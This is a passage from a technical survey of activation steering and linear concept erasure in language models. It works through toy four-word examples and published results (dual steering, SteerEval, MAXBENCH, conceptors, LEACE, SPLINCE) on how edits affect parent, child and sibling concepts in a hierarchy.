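Ablating the dog–cat axis also lowers the total probability of the animals from 0.96 to 0.94, even though the edit was meant to preserve that total and leaves the animal and mammal–bird axes untouched.

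The cause is the exponential in the softmax. The edit changes the logits of dog and cat from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2. Their average stays the same, but the sum of their exponentials falls from 22.8 to 14.8. The logits of sparrow and car don't change, so their probabilities rise from 0.04 to 0.06. Orthogonality keeps the difference between the sparrow and car logits fixed, but it doesn't keep the total probability of any group fixed.

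Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) note in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that "logit differences are not probabilities", a point they apply to earlier work on steering, including Park's own. They study edits that move a hidden state from one concept to a contrasting one. In the four-word model, subtracting two units of the dog–cat axis turns text about dogs into text about cats. The animals' total probability starts at 0.96, dips to 0.94 halfway and returns to 0.96 at the end. The researchers saw a similar dip in real models at intermediate strengths. When they steered an image–text model from cat to dog, a picture containing both animals became the top match partway through.

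Their remedy, dual steering, first fixes the hidden state's target position along the concept direction. Many hidden states meet that requirement. Ordinary steering picks the one closest to the original in straight-line distance, while dual steering picks the one whose output probabilities diverge least from the original ones, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They proved that this choice disturbs off-target outputs as little as possible if a linear probe gives the concept's probability correctly for every hidden state and that probability doesn't depend on which pair of contrasting words is considered.

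Both conditions hold for dog and cat in the four-word model. If the target is zero on the dog–cat axis, dual steering ends at about (1.22, 1.22, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). The probabilities are then 0.46, 0.46, 0.04 and 0.04, and the animals' total stays at 0.96. The method removes the dog–cat component and compensates by slightly strengthening the other two.

Dual steering preserves animal by keeping the whole output distribution close to the original, so some containment of this kind is possible without information about the hierarchy. In experiments on Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model, it preserved off-target outputs better than ordinary steering did, though ordinary steering along a difference in means sometimes kept the totals steady too. Neither method uses the hierarchy, so these experiments do not show whether a hierarchy-aware method would do better.

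### When the axes are not orthogonal

Suppose an estimated animal direction leans towards dog, so that it is (1, 0, 0.5) instead of (1, 0, 0). Subtracting three units of it lowers the logit for dog by 4.5, for sparrow by 3 and for cat by only 1.5. The probability of dog falls from 0.81 to 0.12, but the probability of cat rises from 0.11 to 0.32. Measuring only the probability of dog would make this edit look successful, even though it was meant to suppress all animals and made cat more probable.

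A child's estimated direction can similarly include a component along its parent's direction. If the estimated dog–cat direction is (0.5, 0, 1), ablating it cuts the animal component of the hidden state from 1 to 0.4. The animals' total then falls to 0.90 instead of 0.94.

Without orthogonal axes, a parent edit no longer lowers all the children in proportion, and removing a difference vector no longer leaves the parent's component unchanged. The rule for ratios still holds because it applies to any vector. An edit can also still change total probabilities it was meant to preserve.

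Real models lie somewhere between these cases. When Park and colleagues added a plant-to-animal vector in Gemma-2B, the gap between the logits of mammal and reptile words changed by only −0.06 on average, but many individual words moved relative to each other. The standard deviation across pairs of words was 1.22, and a shift of that size changes the ratio of two words' probabilities by a factor of more than three.

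### When later layers are nonlinear

The four-word model applies the softmax directly to the edited hidden state. In a transformer, an edit first passes through a normalisation step that rescales the hidden state, and through any layers that come after the edit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits as

logits = W · LN(h + αv + R(α))

Here LN is the normalisation, W contains the word vectors, and R(α) is everything the edit changes in later layers beyond the added vector. The four-word model leaves out LN and R(α).

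Normalisation alone can reverse the predicted effect of an edit. Suppose the model rescales every hidden state to the length of the original one, √3. Ablating the animal axis gives (0, 1, 1), which becomes about (0, 1.22, 1.22) after rescaling. Dog's probability then rises from 0.81 to 0.83 instead of falling to 0.76, because rescaling increases the components along the two axes that weren't edited. Dog also goes from 7.4 to 11.6 times as probable as cat, so the ratios between animals are no longer fixed.

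The effect of R(α) is harder to predict because it depends on the text and the layer. If a later layer responds to the mammal component by adding information about fur or pets, ablating mammal early would also prevent that addition. Attention could also restore an ablated component by copying it from another token whose hidden state still contains it. Either response could favour one child over another, even if the edited direction affected them equally at the edited layer. Only experiments can show how well the predictions hold for edits at earlier layers.

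## Steering experiments at different levels of a hierarchy

Steering experiments on whole language models show that an edit can often change which parent concept a model assigns to something. They provide much less evidence on whether an edit affects all of a parent's children or leaves other concepts unchanged. Researchers have compared broad steering targets with narrow ones, but mostly for writing styles, where the broad target isn't necessarily a parent of the narrow one.

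### Swapping one parent for another

Sakata and colleagues steered four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, using trees of locations, research topics, persons, organizations and organisms. For each model, they kept only the parent–child facts it already got right.

Their method starts from two hidden states: the child's, at its last token in one layer, and the parent's, averaged over its tokens in a later layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, they used layers 12 and 21. They approximate the model's computation between the two with a linear map:

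parent ≈ W · child + b

The matrix W records how much each entry of the parent's hidden state changes with each entry of the child's, averaged over eight examples. Running the map backwards, with an approximate inverse of W, turns the hidden state for "Japan" into a vector in the same space as the hidden state for "Osaka". Scaled to length one, this vector represents "part of Japan". Each level of each tree has its own map, so going from cities to countries uses a different map than going from countries to regions.

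To move a child to a new parent, Sakata and colleagues edit the hidden state of the child's last token at every layer:

h ← h + β‖h‖(v_new − v_old)

Here β sets the strength, and ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, which keeps the edit in proportion at each layer. The edit succeeds if the new parent becomes more probable than the old one, even if some third parent is now the most probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, such edits made the model place the Indian city of Silvassa in Japan and identify Hank Aaron as a soccer player instead of a baseball player. LeBron James remained a basketball player when the target was tennis player.

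Sakata and colleagues compared the linear map with two simpler ways of finding a parent's vector. One averages the hidden states of the parent's children, so subtracting one parent's vector from another's gives a difference in means. The other trains a linear classifier, and had the advantage of seeing some of the test data. These are the success rates in Llama 3.1 8B:

| Domain | Averaging | Classifier | Linear map |
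|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organizations | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The linear map's advantage varies between models. In Llama 3.2 3B, its success rates ranged from 0.17 for research topics to 0.75 for organizations, and it beat both baselines in every domain. In Qwen3 14B, the largest model, its success rate was only 0.28 for persons, and averaging did slightly better than the linear map for organisms (0.15 against 0.12) and locations (0.55 against 0.53).

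The wording of the prompt matters about as much as the method. The rates in the table come from multiple-choice prompts that list possible parents. When the prompt was a sentence to complete, ending in "is a" or "is part of", the rate for averaging in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.10 to 0.70 for persons, which is higher than the linear map's rate with multiple-choice prompts. The linear map's rate also rose, to 0.92.

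All three methods give each parent concept one vector, so these results compare ways of estimating that vector. They are only indirect evidence on whether using the hierarchy helps. A direct test would compare the separate maps for each level with a single map trained on all levels.

When Sakata and colleagues trained a map on one domain's tree and used it on another's, the map still identified parents fairly well, but the edits succeeded much less often, and almost never for some pairs of domains. A developer would therefore probably need to train new maps for a tree of hazards.

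### Effects on other children and on ancestors

Sakata and colleagues report no test of coverage or containment, in the paper or its appendices, and moving Paris from France to Germany tests neither. Their success rates are averages over many children and parents, so a vector for "part of France" could work for Paris and Lyon but fail for smaller towns without the averages showing it.

Experiments that edit containment relations can also test the levels above the edit. If an edit moves Silvassa from India to Japan, a consistent model should place it in Eastern Asia instead of Southern Asia, but still in Asia. It should also still place Mumbai in India. Checking these answers would show whether the edit changes Silvassa's position in the hierarchy or only the next word after "is part of".

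The model's answers at different levels can disagree even without an edit. When Sakata and colleagues used their vectors to read out parents, they got India for the Chinese city of Leping, but Eastern Asia and Asia for the next two levels. For dolphins, the vectors correctly gave Cetacea as the order, but then gave Fish instead of Mammal. Separate vectors for each level allow such combinations, so an edit to one level may well make it inconsistent with another.

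The success rates also average over the levels of each tree. Sakata and colleagues plot the levels separately, but they draw no conclusion about whether parents near the top are easier to swap than those near the bottom.

### Broad and narrow targets

Two larger studies ask whether the specificity of a target affects steering. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, introduce SteerEval, a benchmark that covers personality, sentiment and features of language. It describes each behaviour at three levels of detail:

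- Level 1 states what to express, such as enthusiasm.
- Level 2 states how to express it, such as through celebratory emphasis.
- Level 3 requires a particular piece of text, such as the word "hooray".

Each domain has eight concepts at each level. For every concept, the benchmark includes 70 training questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. A language model grades the steered answers from 0 to 4 on the concept, instruction following and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. The table gives this score averaged over the three domains. RePS trains a steering vector, and the prompts describe the target without examples.

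| Model | Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B | RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Difference in means | 2.69 | 2.70 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | RePS | 2.79 | 2.74 | 1.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Prompting | 2.75 | 2.84 | 3.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Difference in means | 2.68 | 2.83 | 0.16 |
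| Llama-3.1-8B | RePS | 2.87 | 2.78 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Prompting | 2.85 | 3.12 | 2.72 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that control often degrades as targets become finer, but the decline is uneven. Difference-in-means steering scores about the same at levels 1 and 2, and slightly higher at level 2 in Llama. Nearly all the loss comes at level 3, where the method scores only 0.09 in Gemma, against 0.07 without steering. One possible reason is that steering applies the same vector at every token, which can make a whole answer more enthusiastic but gives the model little indication of when to write "hooray". Prompting still works well at level 3, so the models can follow such instructions.

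*When is Your LLM Steerable?* reports a similar pattern for 150 concepts, split equally among low, middle and high levels of abstraction. Low-level concepts concern form, such as using emojis or capital letters. Middle-level ones include asking a clarifying question, and high-level ones include answering as a caring peer. Across three models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, steering with the difference in means succeeded in 9–12% of cases for low-level concepts, 21–30% for middle-level ones and 20–27% for high-level ones. The order was the same with probe vectors. Middle-level concepts did slightly better than high-level ones for every combination of model and method, so more abstraction did not always help.

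Neither study shows that a parent concept is easier to steer than its child, because a more abstract concept isn't necessarily the parent of a less abstract one. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* treats "response mentions machine learning" as a high-level concept, although machine learning is a branch of computer science, and using emojis as a low-level concept, although it has children such as using smiling faces. The levels in SteerEval are more closely nested, but they relate a goal to a means of achieving it (expressing enthusiasm and writing "hooray") rather than a category to a subcategory (mammal and dog). Xu and colleagues also score each edit only on its own target, so their scores don't show whether steering towards enthusiasm makes "hooray" more likely.

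Comparing a real parent with its child has a different problem, because the broader target is easier to hit by chance. If the four-word model gives dog, cat, sparrow and car equal probabilities, an animal word has a probability of 0.75 before steering, and "dog" only 0.25. A judge who checks whether a text mentions an animal will therefore find more successes than one who checks whether it mentions a dog, even if both edits are equally good. The bias is reversed for suppression, because suppressing animals means suppressing every kind of animal.

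The steering strength also has to suit each concept. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* labels every output as understeered if the concept is missing, oversteered if the answer no longer makes sense, and successful otherwise. As the strength grows, understeering becomes rarer and oversteering more common, so the success rate rises and then falls. The range of strengths that works is narrow for some concepts and wide for others. Testing mammal and dog at the same strength could therefore favour whichever concept that strength suits better. A better test would tune the strength for each concept and compare the results with how often that concept appears without steering.

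### Whether steering towards a parent reaches its children

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) uses actual taxonomies and comes closer to measuring coverage. Four of its six concepts are hierarchical: animals, countries, vehicles and plants. Animals, for example, divide into mammals, reptiles, birds, amphibians, fish and insects, and mammals include lions and beavers. The other two, days and years, have no subcategories.

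The experiments compared single directions with affine subspaces. An affine subspace consists of a centre point b and every point reachable from it by moving along k chosen directions. The centre is the average hidden state for texts about the concept, and the directions describe how those texts differ. For the concept "animal", the centre should represent what the texts have in common, and moving around it should lead to different animals.

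To steer, Appapogu and colleagues draw a random point s from the representation and move the hidden state part of the way towards it:

h ← (1 − α)h + αs

They repeat this with 30 points for each of five test prompts. One language model grades the text from 0 to 2 on each of the concept, fluency and instruction following. It also lists the animals or other instances that appear. The diversity score measures how evenly these are spread over individual instances and over categories. If every animal in the outputs is a mammal, category diversity is zero. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the concept, fluency, instruction and diversity scores.

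The overall scores below are averages over all six concepts. The "class differences" method builds the affine directions from differences between the averages of labelled classes within a concept. Principal components are the directions along which the texts vary most, and finding them requires no class labels.

| Method | Gemma-3-1B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single difference in means | 1.04 | 1.14 | 1.10 |
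| Affine, class differences | 1.59 | 1.45 | 1.22 |
| Affine, principal components | 1.58 | 1.44 | 1.18 |
| Random points around the centre | 1.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 |

The affine methods clearly beat the single direction in Gemma-3-1B. They also did better in Llama, but the difference was small compared with the variation between concepts and data splits. Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the advantage to the centre point, so it is weak evidence that a parent needs several directions to reach its children. The affine methods did about as well with one direction as with sixteen, and they did worse when the researchers moved the centre to the origin. In the larger models, the centre alone was not enough, as the scores for random points around it show.

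The single direction may also have been at a disadvantage. The rule for drawing points picks negative coefficients as often as positive ones, so it would push away from the concept half the time if applied unchanged to a line through the origin. The usual method is to add a positive multiple of the direction, but Appapogu and colleagues note that when they did this, the outputs often covered only a few instances of the concept. One would expect this if the estimated direction for animals leaned towards particular animals.

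Comparing the two affine methods tests more directly whether information about a concept's classes helps. Class differences use labels for the classes within each concept, while principal components ignore them, and the two score almost the same in all three models. But both methods learned from texts about many different children, so the result suggests that varied examples of the parent matter more than labels for its children, at least when the aim is to produce the concept.

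To test coverage beyond the training data, Appapogu and colleagues held out some of the instances, and in half of their data splits they held out a whole category. Gemma-3-1B produced an average of 72 animals that were not in the training data when steered with class differences, and 41 when steered with the single direction. For countries, the averages were 36 and 11. These counts partly reflect how often the model mentioned the concept at all under each method. On the 0–2 scale for the concept, class differences scored 1.64 and the single direction scored 0.63.

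Diversity is similarly limited as a measure of coverage because it describes only the instances that appear. A method that rarely produces an animal can score well if its few animals come from different categories. In Gemma-3-27B, prompting produced animals more dependably than steering with class differences, expressing the concept almost every time and scoring 1.99 out of 2. But its animals were spread less evenly across categories, with a diversity of 0.67 out of 1, compared with 0.81 for steering.

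The benchmark provides little evidence about containment. Appapogu and colleagues say the concept score measures exclusivity, meaning that the representation contains only the target concept, but it actually measures whether the text expresses the target clearly. A passage about lions and oak trees could therefore receive full marks for animals. The benchmark also does not test whether steering towards mammals alone makes birds more common too.

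### Untargeted concepts as strength grows

Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that, in their simplified model, the effect of steering on an untargeted concept depends on how strongly the steering vector favours that concept's words. This conflicts with a theorem that Park and two co-authors published in 2024, in which steering raises the probability of the target concept and leaves untargeted concepts constant.

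If the vector favours all of the concept's words less than any other words, the concept becomes steadily less probable as the strength increases. If the concept's words fall between the most and least favoured, the concept can gain or lose probability at moderate strengths, but its probability tends to zero at very high strengths in either direction. This is because the output concentrates on the few words that the vector favours most as the strength increases, or least if the direction is reversed. The paper describes this second case as a return to the unsteered value, but its formula gives zero.

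The results disagree partly because they rest on different assumptions. The earlier theorem assumes steering along the concept's true direction and that separate concepts have orthogonal directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume steering with a difference in means, which can include components of other concepts. They suggest that concepts nearly orthogonal to the steering vector may still stay constant. Sibling concepts are less likely to stay constant because their directions share their parent's component.

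Experiments usually count how often a concept appears in generated text, which can also hide small changes in its probability. Taimeskhanov and colleagues' theory tracks the probability of every word, but in their experiments they generated 32 texts for each of 12 prompts at each steering strength, or 384 texts per strength. If steering towards dogs raised the share of texts mentioning cats from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a sample of that size would probably contain no cats either way. A containment test should therefore compare the probabilities of sibling words directly, in addition to checking the generated text.

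These experiments tracked whether target concepts such as joy and evil were present, so they do not test the prediction on sibling concepts. The theory gives reason to doubt that untargeted concepts stay constant, but it covers only disjoint concepts. Dog and mammal are not disjoint, so the theory does not predict how much probability mammal loses when someone steers against dog.

### Combining concepts with conceptors

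A conceptor offers another way to handle related concepts. It is a matrix that keeps the directions in which a concept's hidden states are large and shrinks the others. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, adapt the idea from earlier work on recurrent networks. If R is the average of hhᵀ over the concept's texts, the conceptor is

C = R(R + a⁻²I)⁻¹

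where I is the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, and a is a setting called the aperture. Along each main direction of R, the conceptor multiplies the hidden state by s/(s + a⁻²), where s is the average squared size of the hidden states along that direction. With an aperture of 10, a direction with s = 1 keeps 99% of its component, and one with s = 0.01 keeps half.

Conceptors can be combined in the manner of logical statements. NOT C is I − C, which shrinks exactly what C keeps. AND keeps the directions that two conceptors share:

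A AND B = (A⁻¹ + B⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

Replacing B with I − B gives A AND NOT B, which should keep what belongs to A but not to B. This seems to suit a hierarchy, since a developer might want "fraud and not phishing", or "dog and not mammal" to isolate what is specific to dogs.

The result depends on how much the two subspaces overlap, and removing one concept is least likely to damage the other when overlap is low. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measure overlap on a scale from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to 1 for identical ones. In three models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, sentiment and political leaning overlapped by about 0.19, so applying NOT to sentiment preserved at least 80% of the structure for political leaning. This low overlap also leaves little for AND to keep. For abortion and LGBTQ rights, two related political topics with a moderate overlap of about 0.50, the researchers describe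 both AND and AND-NOT as informative.

A parent and child are a harder case, because the child's subspace can lie entirely inside the parent's. In the four-word model, text about dogs has the hidden state (1, 1, 1) and text about cats has (1, 1, −1). With a large aperture, the dog conceptor keeps the line through (1, 1, 1). Mammal texts include both, so the mammal conceptor keeps the plane spanned by the two hidden states. The dog line lies in that plane, so "dog and not mammal" keeps nothing.

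The difference vector, (0, 0, 1), gives a different result for the same pair. The mammal conceptor includes this axis because mammal texts vary along it. More generally, a parent's conceptor covers the variation among its children, so applying NOT mammal is a softer form of ablating the children's span.

"Mammal and not dog" leaves the line through (1, 1, −2). Projecting text about dogs onto that line gives zero, so all four words become equally likely. Projecting text about cats onto it gives about (0.67, 0.67, −1.33), and "cat" keeps a probability of 0.83. The operation therefore removes dog and preserves its sibling, cat. But for text about dogs it also removes the information that a dog is a mammal, as ablating the whole dog vector did.

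Real conceptors shrink directions gradually, so some of the child concept would remain in "dog and not mammal", and how much depends on the aperture. The closest published case is the pair of political topics, which are more like siblings than parent and child. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found that conceptors produced fewer degenerate outputs than adding a vector, 13% against 58%, across sentiment, political leaning and depression. That is a reason to try conceptors on related concepts, but it doesn't measure coverage or containment within a tree.

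## What linear erasure removes at each level

Linear concept erasure edits hidden states so that no linear classifier can predict a concept from them better than a constant guess. By this standard, erasing all the children of a concept also erases the parent, but erasing the parent can leave every child easy to detect. Both results follow from published theorems and some algebra. The experiments mostly concern gender, dialect and grammar, so they provide only indirect evidence about hierarchies.

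### The condition for linear erasure

Suppose every hidden state h comes with a label z for its class, such as mammal or not mammal. *LEACE* contains a proof that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear classifier predicts the label better than a constant guess does, under any convex loss. Convex losses include cross-entropy and squared error, the usual measures for training classifiers.
- The hidden states of every class have the same mean.
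- Every entry of h has zero covariance with the label.

The first two conditions are linked because the loss is convex. Convexity means that a linear classifier's average loss on a class is never lower than its loss at that class's mean. If all the classes have the same mean, the classifier can therefore do no better than one that makes the same prediction for every input.

Many edits meet these conditions. For a yes-or-no concept, ablating the difference in means is one of them. LEACE is the edit that meets them with the smallest mean squared change to the hidden states:

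h ← h − W⁺PW(h − mean of h)

W whitens the hidden states, P projects onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening, and W⁺ reverses the whitening.

A small example shows the effect of whitening. Let the first entry of h be +1 or −1 at random, and let the second be the first entry plus the label, which is also +1 or −1. Only the second entry covaries with the label. Ablating the difference in means sets the second entry to zero, which also removes its copy of the first. LEACE sets the second entry equal to the first, which removes only the label. The mean squared change to h is 2 for ablation and 1 for LEACE.

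### Parent labels and child labels

What follows for hierarchies is a derivation from that theorem, not a published result. Give each child of mammal its own label, equal to 1 for text about that child and 0 otherwise. If every mammal text concerns exactly one child, the parent's label is the sum of the children's labels, and so are the covariances:

Cov(h, mammal) = Cov(h, dog) + Cov(h, cat) + …

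Erasing the full set of child labels makes every term on the right zero, so the left side is zero too. Erasing mammal makes only the sum zero, so the individual terms can still be large if they cancel.

In the fraud tree, the children overlap, so an email that is both phishing and investment fraud would count twice in the sum. Erasing phishing and investment fraud as two separate labels therefore may not erase fraud. The fix is to use four classes that don't overlap and together cover all fraud: phishing only, investment fraud only, both, and any other fraud.

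The four-word model shows the asymmetry. Take equal amounts of text about dogs, cats, sparrows and cars, and apply LEACE first with the label "mammal or not" and then with the label "dog, cat or neither":

| Text about | Original hidden state | After erasing mammal | After erasing dog and cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | (1, 1, 1) | (0.75, 0.25, 1) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
| Cats | (1, 1, −1) | (0.75, 0.25, −1) | (0.75, 0.25, 0) |
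| Sparrows | (1, −1, 0) | (1.25, −0.25, 0) | (1.25, −0.25, 0) |
| Cars | (0, 0, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) | (0.25, 0.75, 0) |

After the parent-level edit, mammal text and other text have the same mean, as the theorem requires. But a linear classifier can still separate dogs from everything else by checking whether the third entry exceeds 0.5. A second classifier can find cats the same way, and combining the two outputs recovers the mammal label. The child-level edit leaves dogs and cats at the same point, midway between sparrows and cars.

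Child-level erasure removes more dimensions than erasing a yes-or-no parent, which removes one. With k classes, LEACE removes at most k − 1, because the class means' deviations from the overall mean, weighted by class size, add up to zero. Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, also assign k − 1 dimensions to a concept with k values. For a policy with 55 exclusive kinds of harm and a benign class, erasure would remove up to 55 dimensions, just over 1% of a hidden state with 4,096 entries. Labelling may be the bigger burden, since someone has to sort the training texts by child, and the derivation guarantees nothing about a child that nobody listed.

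### Two unlike subtypes

Parent-level erasure can do nothing. For example, if phishing and investment fraud each make up a quarter of the data and lie at +2 and −2 on some axis, while the benign half lies at 0, then fraud and benign text both have a mean of 0. The covariance with the fraud label is zero, so LEACE leaves every hidden state unchanged. A nonlinear rule that labels anything more than 1 away from zero as fraud still finds every case.

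With the three-way label, the class means are +2, −2 and 0. LEACE removes the axis, so all the text ends up at 0. It removes one dimension instead of the maximum of two because the three means lie on a line.

Even a linear rule can find some of the fraud after the parent-level edit. Flagging everything above +1 catches all the phishing and no benign text, so it is right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for a constant guess. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers convex losses, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. A linear classifier trained with cross-entropy would give every text a probability of 0.5, so a developer who used one to check the erasure would conclude that it had worked.

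The problem remains when the numbers don't cancel exactly. If phishing is three times as common as investment fraud, and we add a second axis with all fraud at 1 and benign text at 0, parent-level LEACE makes the second axis constant. On the first axis, it moves phishing to 1.5, investment fraud to −2.5 and benign text to 0.5. The means for fraud and benign text are again equal, but the two subtypes still lie on opposite sides of the benign text. Removing one dimension cannot merge three groups that don't lie on a line, because they span two dimensions.

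A language model's output layer could expose the difference. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) shows that a multiclass classifier's predictions can leak a concept that the same kind of classifier cannot detect directly. In the first fraud example, suppose the logits for "password", "broker" and "the" are x, −x and 0, where x is the position on the axis. The probability of "the" is then 0.33 for benign text and 0.12 for both kinds of fraud, so it distinguishes fraud from benign text.

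### Erasing one child and keeping the parent

A developer may instead want to erase dog and keep mammal. Erasing a yes-or-no dog label across all kinds of text cannot both keep mammal linearly readable and hide dogs among the mammals. The erasure makes the mean representation of dog text equal to the mean for all text. If mammal is still linearly readable, the mean for mammal text differs from the mean for all text, and therefore from the mean for dog text. A linear classifier applied only to mammal text can then still pick out the dogs.

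*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version for any two statistically associated yes-or-no labels. If an edit erases one label across the whole population but leaves the other linearly readable, the first remains readable within at least one group defined by the second.

In the four-word model, erasing dog moves dog text to (0.75, 0.25, 0) and cat text to (1.08, 1.25, −0.67). The second coordinate is the mammal–bird component, which was 1 for both before the erasure. Dog text loses most of this component, which is a failure of containment. The gap between 0.25 and 1.25 can also be used to tell dog text from cat text.

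The edit also doesn't stop the model from writing "dog". The logit for "dog" is a linear function of the final hidden state, so erasure at that layer makes its average the same on dog text and other text, lowering it on dog text and raising it on the rest. For text about sparrows, the probability of "dog" rises from 0.10 to 0.19. Suppressing the word requires steering against it, because erasure only removes information about whether the text concerns dogs.

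Task-Conditional LEACE, a variant proposed by He and colleagues, equalises the means within each group instead of across the population. Applied to dogs within mammals, it moves both dog and cat text to (1, 1, 0), as ablating the dog–cat axis did. A classifier can still predict that mammal text is more likely than car text to be about dogs, but no edit could prevent this while leaving mammal readable.

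Their experiments use images. One tries to erase whether a chest tube is visible in an X-ray while keeping the diagnosis of a collapsed lung. The labels are almost nested, since 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube also show a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attack on the whole set did worse at finding tubes than a guess from the diagnosis alone, but tubes remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. When linear classifiers predicted the diagnosis, the conditional variant recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. It leaked about as much information about tubes within each diagnosis group as LEACE did. Across 85 pairs of facial attributes, such as smiling, information about the erased attribute also survived within groups in all four vision models tested. This supports the general theorem, though none of the pairs is a parent and child by definition.

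Guerner and colleagues point out a related problem with removing all information about a concept. In their example, a language uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular, so removing all information about grammatical number also removes the identity of the verb. They therefore test an edit on artificial hidden states that combine the number component of one text with everything else from another. For dog and mammal, the same recombination could produce a hidden state for a dog that isn't a mammal, and it is unclear what a model should do with that.

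### Protecting a sibling with SPLINCE

LEACE makes the smallest change overall but doesn't favour any particular concept. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE (which the paper first spelled SPLICE), erases one label z while keeping the covariance between the hidden states and another label y exactly as it was:

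P · Cov(h, z) = 0 and P · Cov(h, y) = Cov(h, y)

P is the matrix that edits the mean-centered hidden states. Among all matrices that satisfy both equations, SPLINCE uses the one that changes the hidden states least. A solution exists if, after whitening, the part to erase and the part to protect share no direction.

Erasing dog while protecting cat is possible only if the data also includes text about other things. If dogs and cats make up all the data, the two labels always add up to 1, so their covariances with h are exact opposites and erasing one erases the other. In the four-word model, erasing dog while protecting cat leaves cat text at (1, 1, −1) and moves dog text to the overall mean, but sparrow and car text, which are not protected, each move half a unit towards the dog end of the dog–cat axis. For text about sparrows, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.26, compared with 0.19 under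 LEACE.

Protecting the parent causes a different distortion. If SPLINCE erases dog and protects mammal, sparrow and car text don't move. Dog text moves to the overall mean, so cat text has to move to (1.25, 1.75, 0) to keep the mammal average unchanged. This exaggerates cat text's mammal–bird component, and dogs are still easy to tell from cats.

These are calculations for a toy model, but Holstege and colleagues' experiments on Llama models show a similar overshoot. They wanted a model to ignore gender stereotypes about jobs, such as the idea that plumbers are men, while still using facts, such as that a waitress is a woman. They measured how much each kind of cue multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where 1 means no influence. SPLINCE and LEACE both reduced the influence of stereotypes from between 3.6 and 4.0 to between 0.79 and 0.88. The influence of facts changed as follows:

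| Model | No edit | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

SPLINCE kept more of the factual influence than LEACE in every model. In the two Llama 2 models it raised that influence by more than half, so preserving a covariance exactly doesn't preserve the model's behaviour. Stereotypes and facts about gender are more like siblings than parent and child, so this is the nearest available evidence on protecting a sibling concept.

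Holstege and colleagues proved that retraining a linear classifier on the edited hidden states without regularisation gives identical predictions for SPLINCE and LEACE, because both remove the same directions. SPLINCE's advantage appears when the rest of the model stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model, or when the retraining uses regularisation. They also report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in middle layers.

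### Part-of-speech experiments

The first large tests of LEACE, in 2023, erased part of speech. The label had 18 coarse values, such as noun and verb, so the edit removed 17 dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the directions it uses. After 20 rounds it had removed 360 dimensions from BERT's hidden states, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech more accurately than always guessing the most common one.

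The two methods also gave different results for where BERT uses grammar. When the researchers erased part-of-speech information from one layer at a time, LEACE had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6, but it removes hundreds of dimensions, so much of that effect may have nothing to do with grammar. A comparison of parent-level and child-level erasure could mislead for the same reason if it used a method that removes more than the label requires.

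The researchers then erased parts of speech from every layer of larger models, working from the first layer to the last and fitting each edit on hidden states that the earlier edits had already changed. They measured the model's error in bits per byte of text, where lower is better:

| Model | No edit | Random subspace of the same size | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 |
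| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 |

The edited Pythia model did worse than a baseline that ignores context and uses only token frequencies, which scores 2.66 on the same data. Removing a random subspace of the same size did almost no harm. The damage from erasing a set of child labels therefore depends on how much the model relies on the particular dimensions removed, and the number of dimensions is a poor predictor of it.

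Coarse parts of speech have subcategories, such as singular and plural nouns. The derivation above implies that erasing the coarse label could leave the finer ones readable, but the LEACE experiments didn't test this. The paper ends by calling for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

### What nonlinear classifiers still find

Child labels solve the example of unlike subtypes because each subtype there is a single point. Real subtypes are spread out, and equal means don't imply equal distributions. For example, phishing might contain fake bank alerts and fake delivery notices on opposite sides of its mean, and the same problem would then occur one level down.

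Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured how much survives when the means are equal. They trained small neural networks to recover a label before and after LEACE. They also tested their own method, density matching, which learns a projection that makes the whole distribution of hidden states as similar as possible across classes. The last two columns show the result of applying LEACE and then density matching, and how many dimensions remained:

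| Label | Chance | Before | After LEACE | After both | Dimensions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialect of tweets | 50.0% | 88.0% | 84.5% | 57.2% | 15 of 300 |
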